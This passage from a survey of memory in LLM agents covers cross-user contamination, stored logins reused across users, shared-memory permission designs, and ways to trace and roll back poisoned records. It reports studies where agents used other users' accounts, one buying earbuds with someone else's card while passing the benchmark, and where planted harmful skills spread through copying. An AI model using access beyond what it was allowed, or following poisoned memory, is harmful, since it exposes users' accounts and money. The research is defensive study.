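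Yang and colleagues tested two agents that used GPT-4o. EHRAgent shared a memory of past tasks between users, while MURMUR shared the whole conversation. For each dataset, they wrote conventions that made sense for one user, then matched each with up to three related tasks for a later user. The agent could complete every later task without the convention. They ran each pair three times and counted how often adding the convention changed the output, which directly tests non-interference.

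| Agent and dataset | Meaning of a term | Rule for handling data | Working procedure | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EHRAgent, MIMIC-III patient records | 59.3% | 68.9% | 44.4% | 59.6% |
| EHRAgent, eICU patient records | 88.9% | 66.7% | 63.6% | 70.7% |
| MURMUR, Slack workspace | 83.3% | 20.0% | 66.7% | 57.4% |

EHRAgent reuses stored questions and code, so an unusual definition or rounding rule in them can pass directly into a later answer. Rules for handling data mattered less in Slack, where most outputs are messages instead of calculations.

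The results in the table show that a store can fail non-interference badly even when every user is honest. They don't measure how often contamination happens in ordinary use, because Yang and colleagues chose conventions that could conflict with the later tasks. The table also counts every changed output, and some changes may have been harmless.

Yang and colleagues then had a model rewrite each interaction before storing it. The model removed personal conventions, or stored nothing if it couldn't separate them from the useful content. This reduced contamination from 57% to 6% in the Slack tests, but only from 71% to 33% in the eICU tests. Stored code is probably harder to clean, because a rounding rule deleted from the description may remain in the program.

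### Naming the owner of a stored login

*Whose Credential Is It?* (Liu et al., 2026) studies what happens when an agent retrieves another user's login. It separately measures how often the login reaches the prompt, how often the agent uses it, and how often the other user's account changes. The chance of harm is the product of these three rates, as with memory poisoning.

Researchers pooled 763 past logins from the 99 users of AppWorld, a simulation of everyday apps. Across 414 tasks, a search that returned five notes found another user's login for 84.7% of the apps the tasks required. The figure ranged from 28.9% to 99.6% across 54 versions of the store and search, and only separate stores for each user removed the exposure. For 79.5% of the required apps, every retrieved note belonged to someone else, so an ownership check on the results would have left the agent without a stored login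 for those apps.

The agents rarely used the logins they found. DeepSeek's Flash model entered another user's account in 0 of 60 runs when the notes described past sessions, and in 3 of 60 when the notes presented the logins as facts about the current user.

So and colleagues then created a harder case by replacing the user's login for one app with someone else's valid login. They tested seven models on 35 tasks each and varied only the wording of the memory. The table gives the lowest and highest counts among the models.

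| How the memory presents the login | Runs that used the other account | Runs that changed it |
|---|---|---|
| A record with no owner | 28–33 of 35 | 4–15 of 35 |
| The same record, with the owner's name in a tag at the end | 0–28 | 0–14 |
| The tagged record, with a warning that some sessions served other users | 0–23 | 0–12 |
| A description of a past session, with no owner | 0–20 | 0–12 |
| The same description, naming the owner within the sentence | 0–1 | 0–1 |

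The last two rows differ only in whether they name the owner. Across these tasks and an earlier set, naming the owner reduced misuse from 92 of 305 paired runs to 1. The position of the name matters, since a tag at the end of the line helped some models much less than others.

This test deliberately used a dangerous situation. When So and colleagues restored the user's own login alongside the other one, misuse fell from 31 runs to 1 for DeepSeek and from 31 to none for Claude Sonnet 5. Naming owners also led each model to complete three to five fewer tasks when its memory was accurate. If the system wrote the wrong owner, much of the misuse returned, so the name has to come from an authenticated source.

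A high task score can hide such mistakes. In 29 runs, the agent passed the benchmark's official check while using someone else's account. In one of them, it bought the requested earbuds with the other person's saved card.

Labels are less effective for ordinary preferences. In *Learning from Others, Acting for You* (2026), the prompt named the owner of each preference and gave priority to the current user's preferences. Some agents still followed other people's preferences, such as a taste for hot drinks or business-class flights. For this reason, So and colleagues recommend naming owners as a second layer behind access control.

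### How products separate accounts

*Isolated but Exposed* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Mem0 tie each user's long-term memory to a unique identifier and prevent other users from accessing it. This would stop one ChatGPT or Claude account from searching another's memories, but it would not separate two clients whose work a freelancer handles from the same account. Claude Code keeps a separate folder of notes for each project, which separates the clients' notes only if each client's work is in its own project.

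Mem0 supplies memory software that developers build into their own products, so keeping users' memories separate depends on the product giving it the right identifier. Again, that identifier should come from a verified login. Gao and colleagues also warn that an agent can reveal private memories by including them in requests to outside tools, even when no other user can search the memory store.

### The case for sharing

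If each user's agent has a separate store, every agent has to learn the same lesson for itself. Suppose 200 employees use agents to complete an expenses form, and an agent must fail twice before it learns how. Separate stores would lead to 400 failures, while a shared store could limit them to two. But a wrong lesson in the shared store can reach all 200 employees.

The number of users multiplies both the benefit and the harm, so it doesn't determine by itself whether sharing is worthwhile. Let p be the share of admitted records that are wrong, g the benefit of a correct record to each user, and h the harm of a wrong one. Sharing helps on average if

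(1 − p)g > ph.

If 5% of records are wrong, a wrong record would have to do 19 times as much harm as a correct one does good to cancel the benefit. A large group also spreads the work of careful review across more users, and one correction can reach everybody. But mistakes from shared records happen together, and a company that could cope with 200 wrong payments over several years may not cope with 200 in one morning.

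The benefit depends on how similar the users' tasks are. Liao, He and colleagues (2026) report in *Experience Graphs* on KernelEvolve, Meta's system for optimising programs that run on AI chips. When it reused results from earlier sessions, it reached a target speed about 10 times faster and used 52% fewer tokens per valid solution. These are the company's own figures, for a task where software can run each program and measure its speed. Preferences and office procedures are harder to check and vary more between people. Liao and colleagues also found that reuse can keep the search close to old solutions when it should explore new ones.

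*GateMem* (2026) tests how well agents answer permitted questions, refuse forbidden ones and forget information on request. It uses 91 long scenarios involving several people, with 2,218 hidden checkpoints, and found persistent tension between these three goals across a range of memory methods and models.

### Combining private and shared stores

According to *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026), current multi-agent systems either share all memory among agents or give each agent its own store. The paper suggests an intermediate arrangement in which, for example, a project manager's agent can read summaries of a developer's work but not the code changes.

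Collaborative Memory, which Rezazadeh and colleagues proposed in 2025, combines private and shared stores. According to *AIM* (2026), the system represents permissions as bipartite graphs, in which each line connects a user to an agent. A line between Priya and a testing agent would mean that she may use that agent. Permissions can change over time, and the system keeps a fixed record of each memory's provenance. If Priya loses access to a project, this record could help the system identify shared memories that she should no longer receive.

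*Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Margalit, Cohen-Inger and colleagues, 2026) divides scope more finely. A record may be visible to one agent, a team, a whole organisation, or only the principals a specific policy allows. The search finds relevant records, then removes those the agent isn't permitted to see and resolves conflicts between old and new ones.

Margalit and colleagues tested this approach on MemClaw, a memory service already in production. They observed no leaks between teams in their tests of how records spread, and correctly traced all 50 chains of derived records to their writers. But they found that an agent with a record's identifier could fetch the record directly even if it belonged to another team in the same organisation, because direct fetches checked the organisation but not the team or agent. The operator fixed the fault during the study.

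They also found a problem with corrections. MemClaw rejects new records that closely resemble old ones, and this filter runs before the check for contradictions. The filter could discard "the approval limit is now £500" as a near-copy of "the approval limit is now £5,000", leaving the outdated limit in place for every agent that shares the record. The study covers one service without comparing it to others. Still, it shows that sound permissions can fail on a single route, and that isolation tests don't check whether shared information is current.

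### Promoting a private record

Moving a record from a private store to a shared one widens its scope, so the move needs its own admission check. Ding and colleagues propose that writing to a shared store should never widen scope silently. A cautious default is to let a derived record reach only the principals who may see all its inputs:

scope(d) = scope(x₁) ∩ … ∩ scope(xₙ).

Liao and colleagues follow the same principle when they require a skill to inherit the access policy of the episodes behind it.

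*Entity-Collision* (2026) describes a bug that broke this rule. Alice's agent stored a private note that she was meeting Mallory at 3pm. Another step extracted the meeting as a separate fact but didn't copy Alice's identity, and the software treated facts with no owner as available to the whole system. The developers found the bug before it exposed any outside user's data and fixed it with one line of code. A safer design would hide any record with a missing owner.

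Permissions leave open which private records deserve a wider audience, as *Governed Collaborative Memory as Artificial Selection in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out. Suppose the accounting firm's agent learns that "last year" means July to June for a client whose financial year ends in June. Sharing that rule would reproduce the contamination that Yang and colleagues found. A more useful shared lesson would be to check when a client's financial year ends before calculating annual totals. The firm could promote it as follows:

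1. Remove the client's name and figures, and state when the lesson applies.
2. Test it on other clients' tasks, counting new failures for each client separately.
3. Get the client's consent, and approval from someone responsible for the shared store.
4. Release the lesson to a few users first, keeping the links to its sources.

*Who Remembers What?* (2026) also recommends that users be able to inspect and delete what a shared system has learned from them. It cautions that low leakage in its tests doesn't make access control unnecessary.

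Lin and colleagues describe Zep Agent Skills, which requires a new admission decision when someone publishes a skill to another group's collection. The skill's past runs show why an agent learned it, but the receiving system must decide whether its own users may run it. If someone deletes a run that supports the skill, the system removes the skill from search until someone repairs it.

### Poisoning within one user's store

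Isolation doesn't stop memory poisoning through a principal's own documents. If Priya's agent saves a false procedure from an email, the record belongs to her and never leaves her store, so every ownership check passes. Non-interference can also hold, because it only restricts the influence of other users and the email is one of Priya's own inputs.

*When Prompts Control Robots* (2026) found the same limit in a system with two simulated robots, Alice and Bob. When one model call controlled both, hostile text in Alice's observations also affected Bob in three of five runs in one test and all five in another. Giving each robot its own call stopped the text from spreading from one robot to the other, but didn't protect either robot from hostile text in its own observations.

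Isolation still limits how far a single poisoned record can reach. An attacker's email to Priya would affect only her agent, rather than the agents of all 200 employees. But if the attacker puts the same text on a web page that everyone's agent reads, each agent may store its own copy, and the company could have 200 poisoned stores to repair.

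## Finding and undoing a bad update

The owner of an experience store may learn about a bad record only when the agent does something harmful. Suppose Harbour Paper complains that one of the accounting firm's clients never paid an £8,200 invoice, and the firm finds that its agent sent the money to an account nobody recognises. An investigator would work backwards from the payment:

1. Save a copy of the store, the prompt and the tool log, and note the model version.
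2. List the records the agent retrieved for the payment.
3. Quarantine the suspicious ones and anything the agent derived from them.
4. Rerun the task without each suspect to find out which of them made a difference.
5. Trace the responsible record back to its source, then find everything else that came from that source.
6. Repair the store and test it again.

Quarantine comes before the rerun because it stops further harm and is easy to lift if a record turns out to be sound. Deleting the suspect records at this stage would destroy evidence. Few systems support the whole procedure. Rollback returns a store to a state without a given update and its effects, and Ding and colleagues call it the rarest capability in the literature they surveyed.

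### Which record caused the action

The retrieval log narrows the search, because a record that never reached the prompt can't have influenced the model directly. But agents also retrieve records that don't affect their actions. *Don't Just Trust Your Memory* (2026) examined 355 cases in which an agent failed a task with memory after solving it in all three attempts without memory. A language model compared each failed run with a run without memory, found where they diverged and judged the cause. It linked 184 of the failures (52%) to a memory the agent had followed and found no link to memory in the other 171.

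Even among the 184, the memory was wrong in only 70. In the rest, the agent applied a valid memory to the wrong kind of task (41), misused it (45) or followed it while missing a better one (28). Deleting every memory retrieved before a failure would therefore remove many valid ones. These figures also come from only one model's reading of the runs.

A rerun provides stronger evidence. If m is the suspect record and R(q) is the set of records the agent retrieved for task q, the record's effect on the chance of harm is

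effect(m) = P(harm | q, R(q)) − P(harm | q, R(q) without m).

The investigator can estimate a record's effect by running the agent several times with the record and several times without it. If the agent pays the wrong account in 9 of 10 runs with the record and in none of 10 without it, the record almost certainly contributed. The reruns should use the original model and a simulated payment tool, so that no money moves. The other retrieved records should stay the same, because removing one record from the store lets the next-best match take its place in the prompt. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) calls for a rerun before anyone blames a failure on an agent's history.

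The test can still mislead. If two records contain the same false account number, removing only one doesn't change the action, so neither appears to have caused it. The investigator has to remove them together. A record can also be necessary for a harmful action without being wrong. Without a correct record about how to use the payment tool, for instance, the agent might not have paid anyone. Wang, Zhang and colleagues make a related distinction between influence and support, because a false memory can cause an action without being evidence for it. So the investigator still has to check each influential record against its sources.

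### When investigators blame the model

*The Misattribution Gap* (Ahad, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) examines what can happen without such a test. In its opening scenario, a company finds customer ID numbers in reports to its board, which breaks its own data policy. The company assumes that the model is at fault and retrains it, but the violation returns. The cause is a false policy document in a store that three agents share.

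One study built a system of this kind and planted false policies about financial and medical records. It applied three published methods for explaining agent failures to 64 cases in which a false policy had caused the agents to disclose a prohibited identifier. One method attributed all 64 failures to the model. Another attributed 32 to the model and 32 to memory, and the third gave an ambiguous result every time. The abstract reports only the first result, which makes existing methods look more uniformly wrong than they were. These methods were also designed to find which agent caused a failure and when, so they may be poorly suited to finding a bad document.

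Ahad and colleagues offer a proof that an auditor can't distinguish a poisoned memory from a misaligned model by examining the model and its session logs. However, the proof assumes that the auditor can't tell the false policy from harmless filler, even though the log contains the retrieved text. In their tests, the main model cited the false policy as its authority in 59 of 65 cases. An auditor who read that reasoning would have had a good lead in those cases but would have missed the other six.

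Their alternative is a rerun method called Counterfactual Composition Testing:

1. Run the agents three times with the full store, and continue only if at least two runs produce the violation.
2. Sort the records by how often the agents retrieve them.
3. Remove the most frequently retrieved record and run the agents three more times.
4. If at least two of these runs are free of the violation, name that record as the cause. Otherwise, put it back and try the next one.

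The test identified the planted policy in 21 of 25 attack scenarios. In one of the four misses, the violation didn't recur in the initial runs, so there was nothing to trace. The reported rate of 87.5% (21/24) excludes that case, and including it gives 84%. The test raised no false alarms in 14 harmless scenarios.

These samples are small. The 95% confidence interval for 21 out of 24 runs from about 69% to 96%, and 0 out of 14 is consistent with a false-alarm rate as high as 22%. The real uncertainty is larger because the scenarios reuse eight planted policies across three models. The figures also come from the sixth version of the experiment. Earlier versions identified between 76% and 84% of the planted policies, and two of those versions raised a false alarm. Ahad and colleagues adjusted the number of repeat runs for some models as they revised the experiment, then reported the version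 they judged to have met all their targets, so the figures may be too favorable.

The other three misses involved medical records. One model kept disclosing identifiers after the false policy was gone, which Ahad and colleagues attribute to the model picking up medical vocabulary accumulated in the store. But their agents save the output of each session to the same store, so earlier reports that followed the false policy may have caused the model to keep disclosing identifiers. Removing one record at a time wouldn't reveal this.

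Rerunning can also use a lot of computation. The store held 90 ordinary documents and the planted one, so a full search could take 3 × (1 + 91) = 276 runs. Sorting by retrieval frequency shortens the search when the planted policy matches many queries, as these did. A retrieval log can shorten it further. Each of the three agents retrieved three documents, so at most nine could have influenced a session directly, and testing those would take no more than 30 runs.

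### One bad record and its descendants

Suppose the rerun shows that the £8,200 payment depended on a skill for paying invoices. The skill's provenance leads back through a summary to record B, a rule that the agent saved from a forged payment guide. The investigator then follows the links forward from B and finds two summaries, three skills and the logs of three later runs.

| Item | Made from | Contains the bad rule or an example of it |
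|---|---|---|
| Record B: take a supplier's bank details from its latest invoice | The forged guide | Yes |
| Summary 1: paying suppliers | B and 12 approved payments | Yes |
| Summary 2: month-end work | B and 8 month-end logs | No |
| Skill 1: pay an invoice | Summary 1 | Yes |
| Skill 2: set up a supplier | Summary 1 | Yes |
| Skill 3: match invoices to purchase orders | Summary 2 | No |
| Log 1: the £8,200 payment | Skill 1 | Yes |
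| Log 2: a new supplier's details | Skill 2 | Yes |
| Log 3: 60 matched invoices | Skill 3 | No |

The agent also deleted an older rule about confirming new bank details by phone, because it conflicted with B. In the same period, it wrote 40 records unrelated to B. The firm has a checkpoint (a saved copy of the whole store) from the night before B arrived.

| Repair | What it leaves behind | What it destroys |
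|---|---|---|
| Delete B | Five bad items, and no phone check | Nothing useful |
| Delete B and all its descendants | No phone check, and any bad copies without a recorded link to B | Summary 2, Skill 3, Log 3 and the sound advice in Summary 1 |
| Restore the checkpoint and replay the 40 unrelated updates | Nothing bad, if the checkpoint and those updates are clean | The same useful descendants, until the agent rebuilds them |

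Only restoring the checkpoint brings back the phone check, because deletion can't recover what a bad record caused the agent to delete or overwrite. The firm can then rebuild the lost summaries and skills from the 12 approved payments and the 8 month-end logs, leaving out B.

Replay depends on the same links as deletion. If the agent had Skill 1 in its prompt when it wrote one of the 40 seemingly unrelated records, that record may contain the bad rule too. As Lin and colleagues note, restoring a whole snapshot doesn't require links between individual records. A firm without reliable links could restore the checkpoint and replay nothing, but it would lose all 40 updates.

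### Why deleting the source may not be enough

After the firm deletes B, the agent can still make the same mistake by following Skill 1. It might even write the rule again after reading Log 1, as can happen with honest errors. *SkillJack* (2026) tested a similar repair by deleting poisoned logs from which an agent had derived skills. The skills triggered policy violations in 10 of 25 tasks before the deletion and 8 of 25 after it.

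In *EVOMAL*, Wu, Shi and colleagues (2026) studied harmful code that spreads through copying. Their programming agents kept a library of skills written as code. For each task, an agent saw the code of the five skills whose descriptions best matched the task, then wrote a new skill. The library began with 232 ordinary skills and eight harmful ones. The harmful skills contained the attacker's code inside what looked like standard infrastructure, which encouraged the agents to copy it. The agents never ran the eight planted skills, but they ran nearly all of the copies.

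The share of tasks that produced a harmful copy was

copy rate = P(planted skill retrieved) × P(copied, if retrieved).

Six models each wrote between 31 and 64 harmful skills across 153 software-repair tasks, a rate of 20.3% to 41.8%. DeepSeek-V4-Pro was at the top of that range (78.4% × 53.3% = 41.8%).

To simulate a clean-up, Wu and colleagues removed the eight planted skills after the initial round. They then ran five more rounds, each time replacing half the library with newly written skills. Three of the six models stayed infected. Qwen3-Coder-Next wrote harmful copies in 68% of tasks by the last round, close to the 66.7% when the planted skills stayed in the library. The rate rose by about five percentage points to 29.4% for Gemma 4 and held steady for Devstral. It declined slowly for GPT-OSS and fell to the baseline at once for DeepSeek-V4-Pro and MiniMax-M2.7.

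DeepSeek and MiniMax wrote skills for specific tasks, and later searches never returned the harmful ones. Qwen3 and Gemma wrote general-purpose skills, and harmful ones kept appearing in about 65% of later tasks. DeepSeek had copied the most at first, so a high copy rate doesn't guarantee that an infection lasts. An owner with limited time should therefore check the most widely retrieved descendants first.

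Such code would probably spread more slowly in ordinary use than it did in the experiment. The agents had to write a new skill for each task and couldn't call an existing one, and the 153 tasks were selected because they involved software tools. On the full set of 500 tasks, DeepSeek's rate was 25.8%. Still, the agents had written the copies themselves under new names, so blocking the original skills by name would have missed them. An instruction against this kind of copying kept the rate at or below 6.7%, but it wouldn't remove the harmful skills already in a library.

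### What deleting the descendants costs

*When Self-Evolution Backfires* (2026) compares removing only an agent's harmful skills with removing their descendants too. In each round, the agent solves tasks with its accumulated skills in the prompt, then writes new skills based on those runs. A skill's descendants are the later skills that the agent wrote with that skill in its context. Lin and colleagues, summarising what appears to be the same study (which they cite as Shang et al., 2026), report that removing only the harmful source skills recovered little of the lost performance. Removing all their descendants as well recovered more, but not all of it. This second repair used an oracle, which provided information a real owner wouldn't have, so real repairs would probably recover less.

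*When Self-Evolution Backfires* calls this contamination irreversible and concludes that systems must stop harmful skills before agents can use them. Prevention is clearly easier, but the paper's results concern deletion, and an owner with a clean checkpoint could restore it instead. Some of the loss that remains after deletion may come from the deletion itself. If each new skill is created with all earlier skills in the prompt, it counts as a descendant of every one of them, so deleting a harmful skill's descendants also deletes sound skills.

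A single rule can also mix good and bad advice. *When Non-Adversarial Noise Hurts Learning* (2026) describes a rule that an agent wrote after its task included a distracting sentence. One clause of the rule came from the distraction, and the other described a real requirement of the task. The agent cited the rule on 75 of 80 test questions and got 56 of those right. Deleting the whole rule would also remove the useful clause. If the system recorded provenance for each clause, the owner could remove only the bad one. The owner could instead have the agent rewrite the rule from clean sources.

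### How a checkpoint can bring a revoked record back

Restoring a checkpoint can undo a repair as well as a mistake. Suppose the firm saves a checkpoint on 1 October, before it discovers the problem with B. On 5 October it revokes B, withdrawing permission to use the record. On 8 October a software fault damages the store, and the firm restores the 1 October copy, which brings back B and its descendants. If the checkpoint included the list of revoked records, that list also returns to its 1 October state, and nothing in the store shows that B was ever a problem. Restoration can also bring back private data that a user asked to have deleted, so Lin and colleagues warn that it can conflict with the user's right to have information erased.

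ClawMMU, the memory-labelling design that Hu and colleagues have yet to implement, guards against this by keeping a revocation counter for each source. The counter starts at 0 and goes up by 1 whenever the owner revokes or corrects the source. When the agent derives a new item d, the system saves the counters of all its direct and indirect sources with it. The saved label of d remains valid only if

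c_saved(x) = c_now(x) for every source x of d.

The system stores the current counters outside the checkpoints. After the restore on 8 October, Summary 1 and Skill 1 still list B with a counter of 0, but B's current counter is 1. The system therefore rejects their saved labels, along with B's own, and treats the text as newly arrived. The firm doesn't have to find every copy in every cache and search index, because the system checks each copy when the agent tries to use it.

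This check limits what the revoked text can authorise, but the text may still reach the model. A bad copy would also pass the check if its list of sources left out B. According to Hu and colleagues, the existing system MemTX can revoke derived memories but only partly protects against restores.

A firm with simpler software can get part of the same protection by keeping its list of revocations and deletions outside the checkpoints and applying it after every restore, before the agent starts work.

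### Testing the repaired store

The number of test runs needed to confirm a repair depends on how often the harm occurred before it. If the agent had paid the wrong account in 90% of reruns, ten clean runs would be convincing. If it had done so in only 5%, ten clean runs would still happen about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰) if the repair had done nothing.

The firm should do more than repeat the original payment, because other descendants affect other tasks. It should also have the agent set up a new supplier, to test whether Skill 2 or a copy of it is still in use, and run a set of ordinary tasks to see whether the repair removed something useful. The firm should repeat the tests after the agent has written new records. In the EVOMAL experiment, Qwen3's copy rate rose after the planted skills were gone, so a single check straight after a clean-up could overstate its success.

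### Payments already made and models already trained

Repairing the store doesn't recover the £8,200. The firm still has to contact its bank, tell the client, correct the supplier's details in its accounts and check the other payments that relied on Skill 1. To make such checks possible, Ding and colleagues recommend keeping outside commitments traceable to the stored information that authorised them. Hu and colleagues list actions taken before a revocation as an open problem for ClawMMU.

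Restoring a checkpoint can cause new harm outside the store. If the store holds the only record that the agent paid a genuine invoice, restoring a checkpoint from before the payment erases that record, and the agent may pay the invoice again. The record of completed payments needs to survive the restore, and the agent should check it before making any payment.

Zhou and colleagues point out that a lesson becomes harder to attribute or reverse as it moves from stored records into the model's weights. If the firm had fine-tuned its model on logs that included the £8,200 payment, deleting those logs would leave the weights unchanged. It could test the effect of the training by running the agent with an empty store, first with the fine-tuned model and then with the earlier version. If only the fine-tuned model took bank details from the latest invoice, the training would be the likely cause.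 The firm would then have to go back to the earlier weights or retrain the model without the affected logs.
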